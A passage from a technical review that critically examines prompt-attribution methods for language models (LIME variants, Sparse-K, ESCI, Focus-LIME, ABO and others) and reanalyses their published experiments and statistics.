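Picov and Goru say the number of masks grows logarithmically with the number of parts, while leave-one-out grows linearly. That would be true if c were constant, but in their experiments c also depends on M. In four of the five groups of prompts they tested, the best setting had c equal to M. For eight sentences with k = 4√8, or about 11, that gives around 19 masks if the logarithm is natural, more than twice as many as leave-one-out. Here k is also larger than the number of sentences, as it is whenever k = 4√M and the prompt has fewer than 16 parts. These experiments therefore can't show that Sparse-K saves computation on long prompts.

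They can show whether its masks give better rankings. The test used questions from HotpotQA, with the sentences that annotators had marked as supporting facts as the correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for each length of context:

| Sentences | Examples | Leave-one-out | Best Sparse-K setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.466 | 0.653 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.447 | 0.641 |
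| 9–11 | 99 | 0.498 | 0.622 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.566 | 0.815 |

Sparse-K did better at every length, but Picov and Goru chose the best setting for each group using the same examples they report results on. This inflates the results, most of all in the last group. At that length, four of the settings in their sweep reduce to the same values of k and c, so their scores should differ only because of the random choice of masks. One scored 0.815. The other three aren't listed among the three best settings, so if Picov and Goru tried every combination, each scored at most 0.634, the third-place score. The 0.815 is therefore probably due to a lucky choice of masks.

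### RoPE-LIME against gSMILE

To compare RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, Picov and Goru took 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and marked by hand the five most influential words in each. Both methods used 60 altered prompts, without Sparse-K.

| | gSMILE on GPT-4o mini | RoPE-LIME with Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.248 | 0.364 |
| F1 | 0.368 | 0.508 |
| AUROC | 0.431 | 0.563 |

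RoPE-LIME scored best on all three measures, but its AUROC of 0.563 is only slightly better than chance. gSMILE's AUROC of 0.431 is worse than chance and far below the 0.84 to 0.88 that Dehghani and colleagues reported with their own prompts and labels. Either gSMILE works much less well on these questions or the labels are much harder to match, so the earlier figures don't carry over to new prompts.

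Although Picov and Goru present the test as isolating the effect of replacing the closed model, the two methods also differ in their kernels and in whether they compare texts or probabilities, so the test can't show which change helped. More importantly, agreement with hand labels doesn't show that RoPE-LIME explained GPT-4o mini, because Qwen-8B's predictions may depend on the words people marked even if GPT-4o mini's output depended on others.

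### When a proxy is valid

A proxy is valid for attribution if removing a part of the prompt changes its probability for the response in the same way as it changes the target model's. This is a condition on the effects of removals, and two models can give the same answers without meeting it. Suppose the prompt contains a passage about Australia and the response is "Canberra". With invented code lengths:

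| | Target model | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Without the passage | 1 bit | 9 bits |
| Score of the passage | 0 bits | 7 bits |

The target model learned the capital in training, but the proxy needs the passage to supply it, so a score that is correct for the proxy is too high for the target. The opposite error occurs when a response depends on reasoning that the proxy can't follow. The proxy may then assign the response a low probability whether or not the prompt contains the necessary facts, and so give those facts scores near zero.

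The best evidence for proxies comes from *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which could check them because its target models were open. The paper computed leave-one-out scores for responses written by Llama 3.1 70B, using both that model and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the small models' scores correlated highly with the large model's. Keeping the half of the context that a proxy scored highest retained 90% of the parts with the highest scores from the large model, whereas a random half would retain about 50%.

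This is a much better test than agreement with people's labels, because it compares the proxy with how the target model responds when parts of the prompt are removed. Liu and colleagues focus on the few parts whose scores are high enough to be outliers in a statistical test. A proxy can be good at finding those parts and still rank the less important ones incorrectly.

Each test used models from one family, which share a design and training methods but differ in size. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's 2025 conference slides on *AttriBoT* also list Qwen 2.5 72B as a target, with Qwen proxies from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models from one family are likely to encode many of the same facts and respond to instructions in similar ways. RoPE-LIME pairs Qwen-8B with GPT-4o mini, which comes from a different company, so the AttriBoT results give little support for that pairing. Rauba and colleagues found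 low correlations between different models' word rankings, which also suggests caution, although much of that disagreement may be due to chance.

With an open target, one can correct the proxy's errors by using the proxy only to discard parts of the context and scoring the rest with the target. Liu and colleagues give formulas for the computation this takes. For 100 parts, a 70-billion-parameter target and an 8-billion-parameter proxy, keeping a tenth of the parts makes scoring about 8 times faster than full leave-one-out. Keeping half makes it only 2.8 times faster and still lost about one in ten important parts on HotpotQA.

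A closed model can't rescore a fixed response, but it can generate new ones. Someone using RoPE-LIME can remove the highest-scored parts of the prompt, sample several new answers from the closed model, and compare them with several answers to the full prompt. If the answers don't change, either the proxy's scores were highest for the wrong parts or the rest of the prompt makes up for the missing ones. It also helps to compute the response's code length under the proxy with the full prompt. If the code length is very high even then, the proxy's scores are probably a poor guide to why another model wrote the response.

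### ESCI's two networks

ESCI, which Rezaee and colleagues introduced in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explains a response without running any language model on altered prompts. It works with whole sentences, converting each into an embedding. A first network takes the embeddings of a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the energy, which is low when the two match.

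To train it, Rezaee and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with the target model's responses. For each true pair, they made false pairs and minimized

loss = −log [ h(true pair) / (h(true pair) + Σ h(false pairs)) ]

where h is exp(−energy/0.1) and the sum runs over the false pairs. With one false pair, and energies of 0.2 for the true pair and 0.5 for the false one, the two values of h are 0.135 and 0.007. The fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the energies were equal, the loss would be 0.69, so training pushes them apart.

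The choice of false pairs determines what the network learns. Some false pairs combine the prompt with an answer by a person or another language model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, which teaches it what content belongs together. Rezaee and colleagues tested the trained networks on 500 examples, each with one sentence that was the true source of a statement and another that was only about the same topic. The network trained only on style preferred the true source 57.2% of the time, close to guessing. Training only on content raised this to 84.2%, and a mixture with 90% of the weight on content reached 95.4%. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the examples, the test measures whether the network recognizes a logical connection but doesn't show whether the target model used it.

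A second network, the interpreter, takes a prompt, a response and one or more chosen sentences of that response, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each prompt sentence. Its training minimizes

energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(other sentences, target) + 0.005 · (sum of the numbers)

where the target is the chosen part of the response. In the packing prompt, selecting "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" might give "Pack an umbrella" an energy of 0.1, while the other two sentences give it 0.8. The total is 0.1 − 0.8 + 0.005 = −0.695. Selecting "Answer briefly" instead might give 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.805, so training favors the sentence about rain. The last term discourages the interpreter from selecting everything.

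Once trained, the interpreter produces each explanation in one pass. The whole system has 181 million parameters, and training took about 30 hours on two modest GPUs.

### ESCI's results on HC3 and WikiBio

Rezaee and colleagues first measured plausibility on HC3, a collection of everyday questions such as why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six". They had five language models judge which prompt sentences mattered to GPT-4o mini's responses. ESCI's top choice received one of a judge's two highest scores, including ties, between 64% and 75% of the time.

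This is hard to interpret without a random baseline. The sample prompts have only two to four sentences, and a random pick from four would land in the top two half the time. The samples also include clear disagreements between ESCI and GPT-4o. For the part of one answer about "half a dozen", ESCI gave the request "Explain like I'm five" a score of 0.82, while GPT-4o gave the request 0 and the question itself 0.70. The answer mentions boxes of cookies, so ESCI could well be right. Removing the request from the prompt would have shown which score was more accurate.

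WikiBio allows a clearer test. Each prompt lists about 15 facts from a Wikipedia infobox, one per sentence, and the model turns them into a short biography. Rezaee and colleagues gave the model only the selected facts and measured how well the new text preserved the chosen sentence of the original biography. They repeated this with only the unselected facts and subtracted the second score from the first. A large positive gap means the selected facts were more useful than the others for reproducing that sentence.

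They measured preservation in three ways: whether the new text logically implies the sentence, according to a separate classifier; the cosine similarity to the closest new sentence; and the log-probability of the original sentence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

| How the facts were selected | Implication | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
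| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Llama judging its own response | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did better than ESCI on all three measures. Simply matching the words of the facts to those of the sentence also did better than ESCI on two of them, by a wide margin. Rezaee and colleagues attribute these results to shared wording and treat implication as the most reliable measure because it doesn't penalize paraphrases. That is reasonable, but a biography written from a list of facts mostly restates them, so shared wording is good evidence of influence on this task.

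The implication measure blurs the difference between keeping a fact and losing it, because Rezaee and colleagues discard the classifier's neutral label and compare only implication with contradiction. A new biography that never mentions the player's birthplace should count as neutral on that fact, but it still gets a score between 0 and 1.

The random baseline is also weaker than it looks because it selects few facts. Its gap compares those few with the many that remain, and the larger group usually preserves more. If it selected half the facts at random, its gap would be near zero. Methods that select more facts therefore have an advantage, so the gaps are hard to compare unless every method selects the same number.

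The paper reports the same tests on Gemma-2-9B, but these figures add little evidence. For ESCI, LIME, word matching and Gemini alike, the implication score for Gemma is exactly 0.180 higher than for Llama with only the selected facts, and exactly 0.060 higher without them. Independent experiments on two models are very unlikely to differ by the same amounts for four methods. The log-probability figures show similar constant shifts. Until Rezaee and colleagues explain this, it is safer to rely on the Llama results alone and treat even those with some caution.

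### The two LIME baselines

Both versions of LIME removed random sentences from the prompt, using up to 1,000 masks, and fitted a lasso with a kernel. The text-only version compared the new biographies with the target sentence using BERTScore, while the log-probability version computed the log-probability of the target sentence. On Llama, the gap on the implication measure was 0.131 for the text-only version and 0.149 for the log-probability version, so log-probabilities helped only a little. Leave-one-out with log-probabilities scored 0.123 and needed far fewer passes.

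The text-only version may be biased because it compares a whole new biography with a single sentence, and BERTScore falls when the biography contains a lot of other material. Removing an unrelated fact shortens the biography and can raise the score, which makes the fact look harmful to the sentence rather than irrelevant. Comparing the sentence with its closest match in the new biography would avoid this.

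LIME's advantage in accuracy requires many calls. If LIME makes 1,000 calls per prompt, its total exceeds ESCI's 20,000 training calls after 20 prompts. But 1,000 calls is a lot for 15 sentences. If 32 masks were enough, as in ContextCite's experiments, with one call per mask, ESCI would save calls only after 625 prompts.

### Learned associations and actual influence

ESCI's scores describe associations between prompt sentences and response sentences. Rezaee and colleagues call this observational attribution and distinguish it from causal modeling. AT2 learns from the measured effects of removing parts of the prompt, whereas most of ESCI's training leaves the target model's prompt intact. In an occasional extra step, the target model answers prompts reduced to the selected sentences, and the first network adjusts to the new responses. Rezaee and colleagues found this step optional on standard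 benchmarks.

One of the WikiBio examples shows why the distinction matters. The prompt gave a baseball player's birth date as 28 March 1969, and Llama wrote that he was born on March 28, 1968. Any method that matches related sentences will connect the two, probably correctly, since the day and month agree. But it would also connect them if Llama had ignored the prompt and recalled the date from its training.

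Unusual prompts are a bigger problem, because the network can only apply associations it has learned. If a biography prompt included "End every answer with the word heron", nothing in the WikiBio training data would link that sentence to a response ending in "heron". Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that their trained networks are specific to one task. ESCI is therefore best suited to a service that handles many similar prompts and occasionally checks the scores by removing sentences and querying the model again. It is poor for investigating a single strange response, because the cause may be something the network has never seen.

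## When altered prompts stop being normal text

Removing words is a fair test of their influence only if the model treats the shortened text as normal input with less information. LIME makes this less likely because it removes about half the words on average. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the standard text version, in which removing a word removes every occurrence of it. The surrogate may therefore learn how the model reacts to broken sentences rather than which words mattered.

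### One sentence under several masks

Suppose a classifier labels this book review positive:

| Words removed | Text the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| none | Her first novel was never dull, though its ending felt rushed. |
| never | Her first novel was dull, though its ending felt rushed. |
| first, was, though, its, felt | Her novel never dull ending rushed |
| Her, novel, never, though, ending | first was dull its felt rushed |
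| Her, first, was, dull, its, rushed | novel never though ending felt |

Deleting "never" leaves a normal sentence with a different meaning, so the change in the output is good evidence about that word. The last three texts are unlike anything in a collection of reviews. The classifier still returns a probability for each, but its training gives little reason to trust that number.

Suppose the probability of "positive" falls by 0.05 for each missing word because the text looks less like a review. A linear surrogate then adds 0.05 to every word's coefficient. If "rushed" actually lowers the probability by 0.03, its coefficient becomes +0.02, so it wrongly appears to support "positive". The size of this error also varies between words. For example, "was" may rank higher than "first" only because removing "was" breaks the grammar and removing "first" doesn't.

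*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) measures this distortion, known as missingness bias, as the KL divergence between how often a model chooses each answer on altered inputs and on normal ones. Suppose a model chooses A, B, C and D equally often on normal questions, but with half the words removed it chooses A 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The bias is then 0.64 bits. Removing words would seem to have little effect when the original answer was A and a large effect when it was B, whichever words were removed.

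Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, corrects the model's outputs instead of the text. It learns a linear adjustment to the model's answer scores so that its answers to altered inputs match its original answers more often. They report less bias for Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, but show better LIME explanations only for brain scans. The training target is also imperfect, because an altered question should sometimes get a different answer, such as when a mask removes the decisive symptom.

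### What *Double Trouble* found

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much altered text lowers the accuracy of BERT classifiers on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of movie reviews (SST), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and answering questions about paragraphs (MultiRC). The table shows the drop in percentage points.

| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
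|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's masks | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Some of the larger fall occurs because removing half the words also removes information the classifier needs. The small falls in the first row suggest that broken text is a minor problem for leave-one-out.

Pham and colleagues then tested whether filling the gaps with BERT's predictions improves attribution. Kim and colleagues had claimed that it does for methods that score one word at a time by averaging over replacements. Pham and colleagues found that the advantage depended on the test. Each test below alters the highest-scored words in SST sentences until 20% of the words have changed, then measures the classifier's remaining confidence. Lower confidence indicates better attribution.

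| How the test alters words | Scores from BERT replacements | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each method scored better on the test that altered text the way it does. To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues also deleted the highest-scored words from the training and test data and trained new classifiers. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 74.6% when leave-one-out ranked the words and 76.2% when BERT replacement did, compared with 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. Leave-one-out was slightly better at this level, but the two methods didn't differ significantly at higher percentages or when BERT replaced the words instead.

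One reason is that a good infiller tends to restore the original word, which leaves the text unchanged and hides the word's effect, as with "France" in the bits-saved example. BERT's first choice matched the missing word 49% of the time on SST, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. In "a good stepping stone", it gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98. A better infiller would restore more words and hide more of their effects. In another example, "hot", "air" and "balloons" kept scores near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer three times, so those scores revealed almost nothing about the classifier.

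LIME suffers from the same problem, but less severely. If the infiller restores a word in a share r of the masks that remove it, and the words' effects simply add up, then

measured coefficient = (1 − r) × actual effect

Suppose BERT always restores "stepping" when "stone" is present and never when "stone" is missing. Leave-one-out with infilling then gives "stepping" a score of zero, because BERT puts the word back and the prompt doesn't change. About half of LIME's masks that remove "stepping" also remove "stone", so LIME with infilling keeps about half of the effect of removing "stepping".

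Pham and colleagues tried this version of LIME on SST, using 1,000 altered texts per sentence and BERT's most likely word for each gap. The retraining test gave these accuracies, where lower is again better:

| Share of words deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT infilling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

Infilling helped LIME at every level, but it didn't improve agreement with the words people marked. The retraining result is only indirect evidence of which words the original classifier used, because it tests whether the deleted words helped new classifiers predict the label. With LIME's ranking, accuracy rose between the 20% and 30% levels, which lost information alone can't explain. The pattern of remaining words may have helped the new classifiers predict the label.

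### LIME-LLM's fluent alternatives

A large language model can follow an instruction not to restore the original word. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use one to write 20 altered versions of each sentence:

1. Choose a mask and keep the unmasked words exactly as they are.
2. For half of the versions, ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps with words that preserve the classifier's label.
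3. For the other half, ask for words that should change the label, and forbid synonyms of important masked words. The masks here favor words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words.
4. Run the classifier on all 20 versions and fit a linear surrogate, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

If the mask removes "never" and "dull" from the review, a label-preserving version might begin "Her first novel was consistently gripping" and a label-changing version "Her first novel was painfully slow". Each mask produces one text, and the unmasked words stay the same. An earlier method, LLiMe, paraphrases freely, which makes it hard to tell which of several changes affected the output.

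Mihaila and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on 150 sentences that the classifiers had labeled correctly. They took 50 from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts), and CoLA (grammatical errors).

They scored the rankings by ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used to test gSMILE. Random scores give 0.5. Two marked and three unmarked words make six pairs of one marked and one unmarked word, and scoring the marked word higher in four of them gives 0.67.

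The second row of the table is 1 minus the first, which is what LIME would score if one reversed its ranking.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME, reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's claimed gain of 34% to 135% over LIME comes from dividing its scores by LIME's. On CoLA, 0.598 is 135% more than 0.255, but 0.255 is far below the chance score of 0.5, and reversing LIME's ranking would beat LIME-LLM on both CoLA and HateXplain. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's CoLA score to broken sentences that provide no signal, but a lack of signal would produce a score near 0.5. A score this low suggests a systematic reversal, which could happen if LIME's scores referred to the opposite class. PartitionSHAP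 also deletes words, and it scored slightly above chance on all three datasets. LIME-LLM's gain over PartitionSHAP is 10% to 29%.

The reference labels come from human judgment, so the test measures plausibility. The labels may also favor LIME-LLM. According to the paper's main text, two people labeled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, but according to an appendix, they verified highlights that a language model had proposed. If that was a Claude model, LIME-LLM may agree with the highlights more easily because it uses Claude to alter the sentences. Choosing masks that favor strong sentiment words also tends to increase agreement with the labels. Running LIME-LLM on a randomized classifier, as Pham and colleagues did with BERT replacements, would show how much of the ranking comes from the classifier.

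Using a language model as the infiller also has practical drawbacks. LIME-LLM took about 58 minutes for the 150 sentences. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked its paraphrases.

### Focus-LIME and long documents

Long documents make LIME's sampling problem worse. With 1,000 masks and a 6,000-word contract, LIME has one mask for every six words, far too few to estimate 6,000 coefficients reliably. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a proxy model to decide which words to alter:

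1. Divide the document into paragraphs and score them by running LIME on the proxy.
2. Keep the highest-scoring paragraphs, split them into sentences, and score those. Continue until the selected region is small enough.
3. Keep each word in the region with probability 1/2 and leave the rest of the document unchanged.
4. Run the target model on these altered documents and fit a linear surrogate to its outputs.

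With a region of 100 words, 1,000 masks amount to ten per word. Each mask removes about 50 words, less than 1% of the contract, so most of the document stays normal. The selected passage is still full of gaps, because Focus-LIME confines the broken text to a small area but doesn't repair it. The final scores come from the target model, so the proxy only has to find the right region.

Liu and colleagues tested yes/no questions about legal contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (Qasper). The table shows how much the probability of the original answer fell on average after they deleted the highest-scored words, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the proxy.

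| Documents and target model | 10 words deleted | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, GPT-4o | 0.221 | 0.452 | 0.753 |
| Contracts, DeepSeek V3 | 0.164 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
| Papers, GPT-4o | 0.102 | 0.356 | 0.408 |
| Papers, DeepSeek V3 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.375 |

Ordinary LIME with 1,000 masks scored 0 throughout, as did explanations from the proxy alone with 10,000 masks. Deleting 100 poorly chosen words from a long document therefore didn't change the answer, which suggests that missing words alone don't explain the drops in the table. A stricter control would delete 100 neighboring words from an irrelevant passage, because Focus-LIME's words come from a small region, and removing them damages that region more than scattered deletions would.

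The narrowing seems to explain most of the improvement. A version without the proxy did about as well as Focus-LIME, so the proxy mainly reduces calls to the target model. The proxy-only baseline scored single words across the whole document without narrowing the search first, so the experiment can't show whether a proxy that did both the narrowing and the final scoring would do just as well.

On IMDb movie reviews, Liu and colleagues narrowed the region one step at a time. The best stage was 11.4% better than the original on average and 32.2% better for the top ten words. These gains are inflated if they chose the best stage using the same deletion measure, because the original is one of the stages, so the best stage can't score worse than it.

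They also compared GPT-4o's explanations with passages that legal experts had marked in the contracts. When Focus-LIME selected twice as many words as the experts had marked, it found 91% of the marked words. This result is useful for someone checking a contract, but the comparison again measures plausibility.

### Natural rewrites as a test

Fluent alternatives can also test another method's ranking of tokens. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) trains editor models to fill gaps so that a text fits a requested label. The test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method scored highest, and the editor fills the gaps to try to change the label. If the label stays the same, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A better ranking should need fewer replaced tokens to change the label.

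They first checked whether the rewrites were normal text for Gemma-2b, the model under study. They called a text abnormal if Gemma-2b gave it a lower likelihood than it gave 99% of 200 original SST-2 sentences. The table shows the share of abnormal texts. The ranges cover three attribution methods, and the range in the first row also covers three editors.

| How the top tokens changed | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
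|---|---|---|
| Editor rewrote them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced by a mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |

The second column matters more for prompt attribution because most people use instruction-tuned models without training them further for one task. For these models, replacing a word with a mask token works worse than deleting it, and using an editor works much better than either.

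Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the low figures for the fine-tuned model as a sign of resilience to damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting unusual text, which could produce the same low figures. The BERT classifiers in *Double Trouble* were fine-tuned too, and LIME's masks still lowered their accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

On SST-2 with the smallest editor, the test masked these average shares of the tokens before the label changed or the test reached its limit:

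| Attribution method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Blanking one token at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Random ranking | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Kernel SHAP, the only surrogate method in the comparison, was barely better than random. For the instruction-tuned model, no method consistently beat random on AG-News, a set of news items in four categories.

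A changed label shows that the editor could reverse the output by rewriting those positions, but it doesn't prove that the original words caused that output. In "The film opens in Paris and is a delight", an editor could replace "opens in Paris" with "is a complete disaster" and perhaps change the label, although "delight" caused the original one. The random baseline helps reveal this problem, since editors often succeed before reaching the 50% limit even when the masked tokens are arbitrary. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model it is trying to influence.

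### Evidence from generated text

Most of these results concern classification. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma can write free text, but in these experiments they answered yes or no, picked an option or assigned a label. Some of the remedies are hard to extend to free text. LIME-LLM needs a label to preserve or change, which a paragraph of advice doesn't have. MCal's matrix would need 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

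*CELL your Model* (2024) replaces the label with a score based on comparing an altered prompt's response with the original input. It masks and refills parts of the prompt, then searches for a version whose response contrasts with the original. The infiller can be BERT, which fills each gap with one word, or a model such as T5, which can use several.

Replacing a word with several words also shifts the text that follows. For example, changing "briefly" to "in one short sentence" moves every later word three places. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation directly, apart from any effect through the prediction, and calls separating the two effects a major challenge.

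ReAGent provides the most direct evidence on next-word prediction. Zhao and Shan replaced tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and found that two other sources of replacements worked poorly. They report that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than seven other methods, including LIME. But ReAGent differs from LIME in much more than how it fills gaps, and their faithfulness measures randomly blank parts of the tokens' embeddings, which also makes the input unnatural. C-LIME's advantage over LIME on summaries is similarly hard to interpret because the two methods differ in more than how many units they remove.

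For a long prompt, removing whole sentences or instructions is a sensible first step because the remaining sentences stay grammatical. A developer who needs scores for single words can replace each high-scoring word with several fluent alternatives that are not synonyms. The developer can also compare deleting the high-scoring words with deleting the same number of low-scoring words from the same passage. If the response's code length grows about as much in both cases, the scores may mostly reflect damage to the text.

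## Tests with planted facts and edited prompts

Most of the tests so far compare attribution scores with people's judgments, such as the keywords people chose for gSMILE's accuracy test, or with the effects of the same kind of deletion that produced the scores. Hackmann and colleagues' suffixes and ContextCite's hostile instructions had checkable effects, but each test covered one main method. Three newer studies start from a known cause: a fact hidden in a long prompt, a fact added to the model's training, or a prompt edit whose effect the researchers measured.

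### Chance levels

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often random scores would succeed. If one word in a 40-word prompt is planted, it lands in a random top three 7.5% of the time (3/40). If eight of the 40 words form a planted sentence, and a hit means that any of them reaches the top three, random scores succeed about 50% of the time.

The number of hits a method needs before luck becomes an unlikely explanation depends on the number of prompts. With 20 prompts and a chance level of 7.5%, random scores get four or more hits about 6% of the time and five or more about 1% of the time, so a method needs at least five.

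### A password hidden in a long prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a password in a long prompt and checked whether attribution methods (also called saliency methods) could find it. Each prompt contained:

- a system prompt, with instructions such as keeping the response short
- distractor text on unrelated subjects, such as a weekend on an island off Maine
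- a planted message inside the distractor text: The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"
- a question at the end asking for the password.

The researchers invented Hagazin, so no model could have learned its password in training. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model used the message. Before scoring any tokens, the researchers checked that the model answered correctly.

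Each method then scored every prompt token for its influence on "Yin". Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores to add up to 1 and measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total that went to the system prompt, the message and the question. They averaged this ratio over different positions of the message. The table shows hit ratios as percentages for prompts of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The chance level is the hit ratio when every token gets the same score.

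| Method | How it scores a token | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 | Mistral 7B, 1,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Same score for all | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Input × gradient | Embedding times gradient | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| TDD | Converts internal representations into token probabilities | 15.57 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 |
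| TokenSHAP | Estimates Shapley values from random subsets of tokens | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 |
| AtMan | Changes the attention paid to the token | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | Adds up attention, using coefficients learned from removals | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| ABO | Optimizes extra attention for each token | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

TokenSHAP and AtMan are perturbation methods, and AT2 is a surrogate method. AtMan perturbs the model's attention rather than the text. Zhang and colleagues also tested their own method, ABO, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. They report the attention rollout results only in a chart.

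They conclude that existing methods become much less accurate in long prompts. The hit ratio exaggerates the decline, because it falls as irrelevant tokens are added even if the ranking stays perfect. Suppose 75 relevant tokens each score 5 and 925 irrelevant ones each score 1. Every relevant token outranks every irrelevant one, but the relevant tokens hold only 375 of the 1,300 total points, so the hit ratio is 29%. With 3,925 irrelevant tokens, it would be 9%.

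A fairer comparison asks how much higher the average relevant token scores than the average irrelevant one. If h is the hit ratio and c is the chance level, the answer is

[h / (1 − h)] / [c / (1 − c)]

Applying this formula to the published figures gives:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 | Mistral 7B, 1,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
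| AtMan | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 8.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the long prompts than in the short ones. Its hit ratio fell only because there were many more irrelevant tokens, so the ratio doesn't show that the message ranked low. The problem Zhang and colleagues describe still matters to anyone who sums scores over passages, since a long irrelevant passage can have a large total.

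The hit ratio also doesn't show whether the message ranked high, because the system prompt and the question count as correct too. A method that put its whole score on the first token of the system prompt would have a hit ratio of 100%. This could favor methods based on attention, since early tokens often receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. The share of cases in which "Yin" itself reached the top three would be a clearer measure.

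Simple word matching could also find the message, because "Hagazin" appears only there and in the question. Zhang and colleagues wrote a harder prompt with three contradictory messages, which give the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The models tended to choose whichever message came first. When they do, a faithful method should score that message above the other two. Word matching can't do this, because the three messages use almost the same words. Zhang and colleagues used this prompt to develop ABO, but it would also make a good test.

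### Attention Bias Optimization

Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) came from an experiment with the contradictory messages. When Zhang and colleagues increased the model's attention to the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, making it more likely than "Yin". ABO learns how much extra attention each token needs to support a given output.

Before a layer turns its raw attention scores into proportions, ABO adds a number α(i) to the score of prompt token i. The same number applies in every layer and attention head. ABO then adjusts these numbers over 50 to 200 steps to minimize

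loss = −log p(output token | prompt, α) + λ · Σ σ(α(i))

where σ converts each α(i) into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token keeps a high α(i) only if attention to it makes the output more probable. The learned values are the attribution scores.

On single-token passwords, ABO's hit ratio was 7.5 to 24.9 percentage points above that of the best other method, depending on the model and prompt length. With passwords of several tokens, its hit ratio was only a few points lower and still the highest. But the penalty pushes most scores toward zero, which raises the hit ratio. Setting AT2's lowest scores to zero could raise its hit ratio too, without changing the order of the remaining tokens.

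A pruning test gives better evidence for ABO's ranking, because it uses only the order of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from question-answering prompts and measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy:

| Method | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for all | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AtMan | 80.9% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
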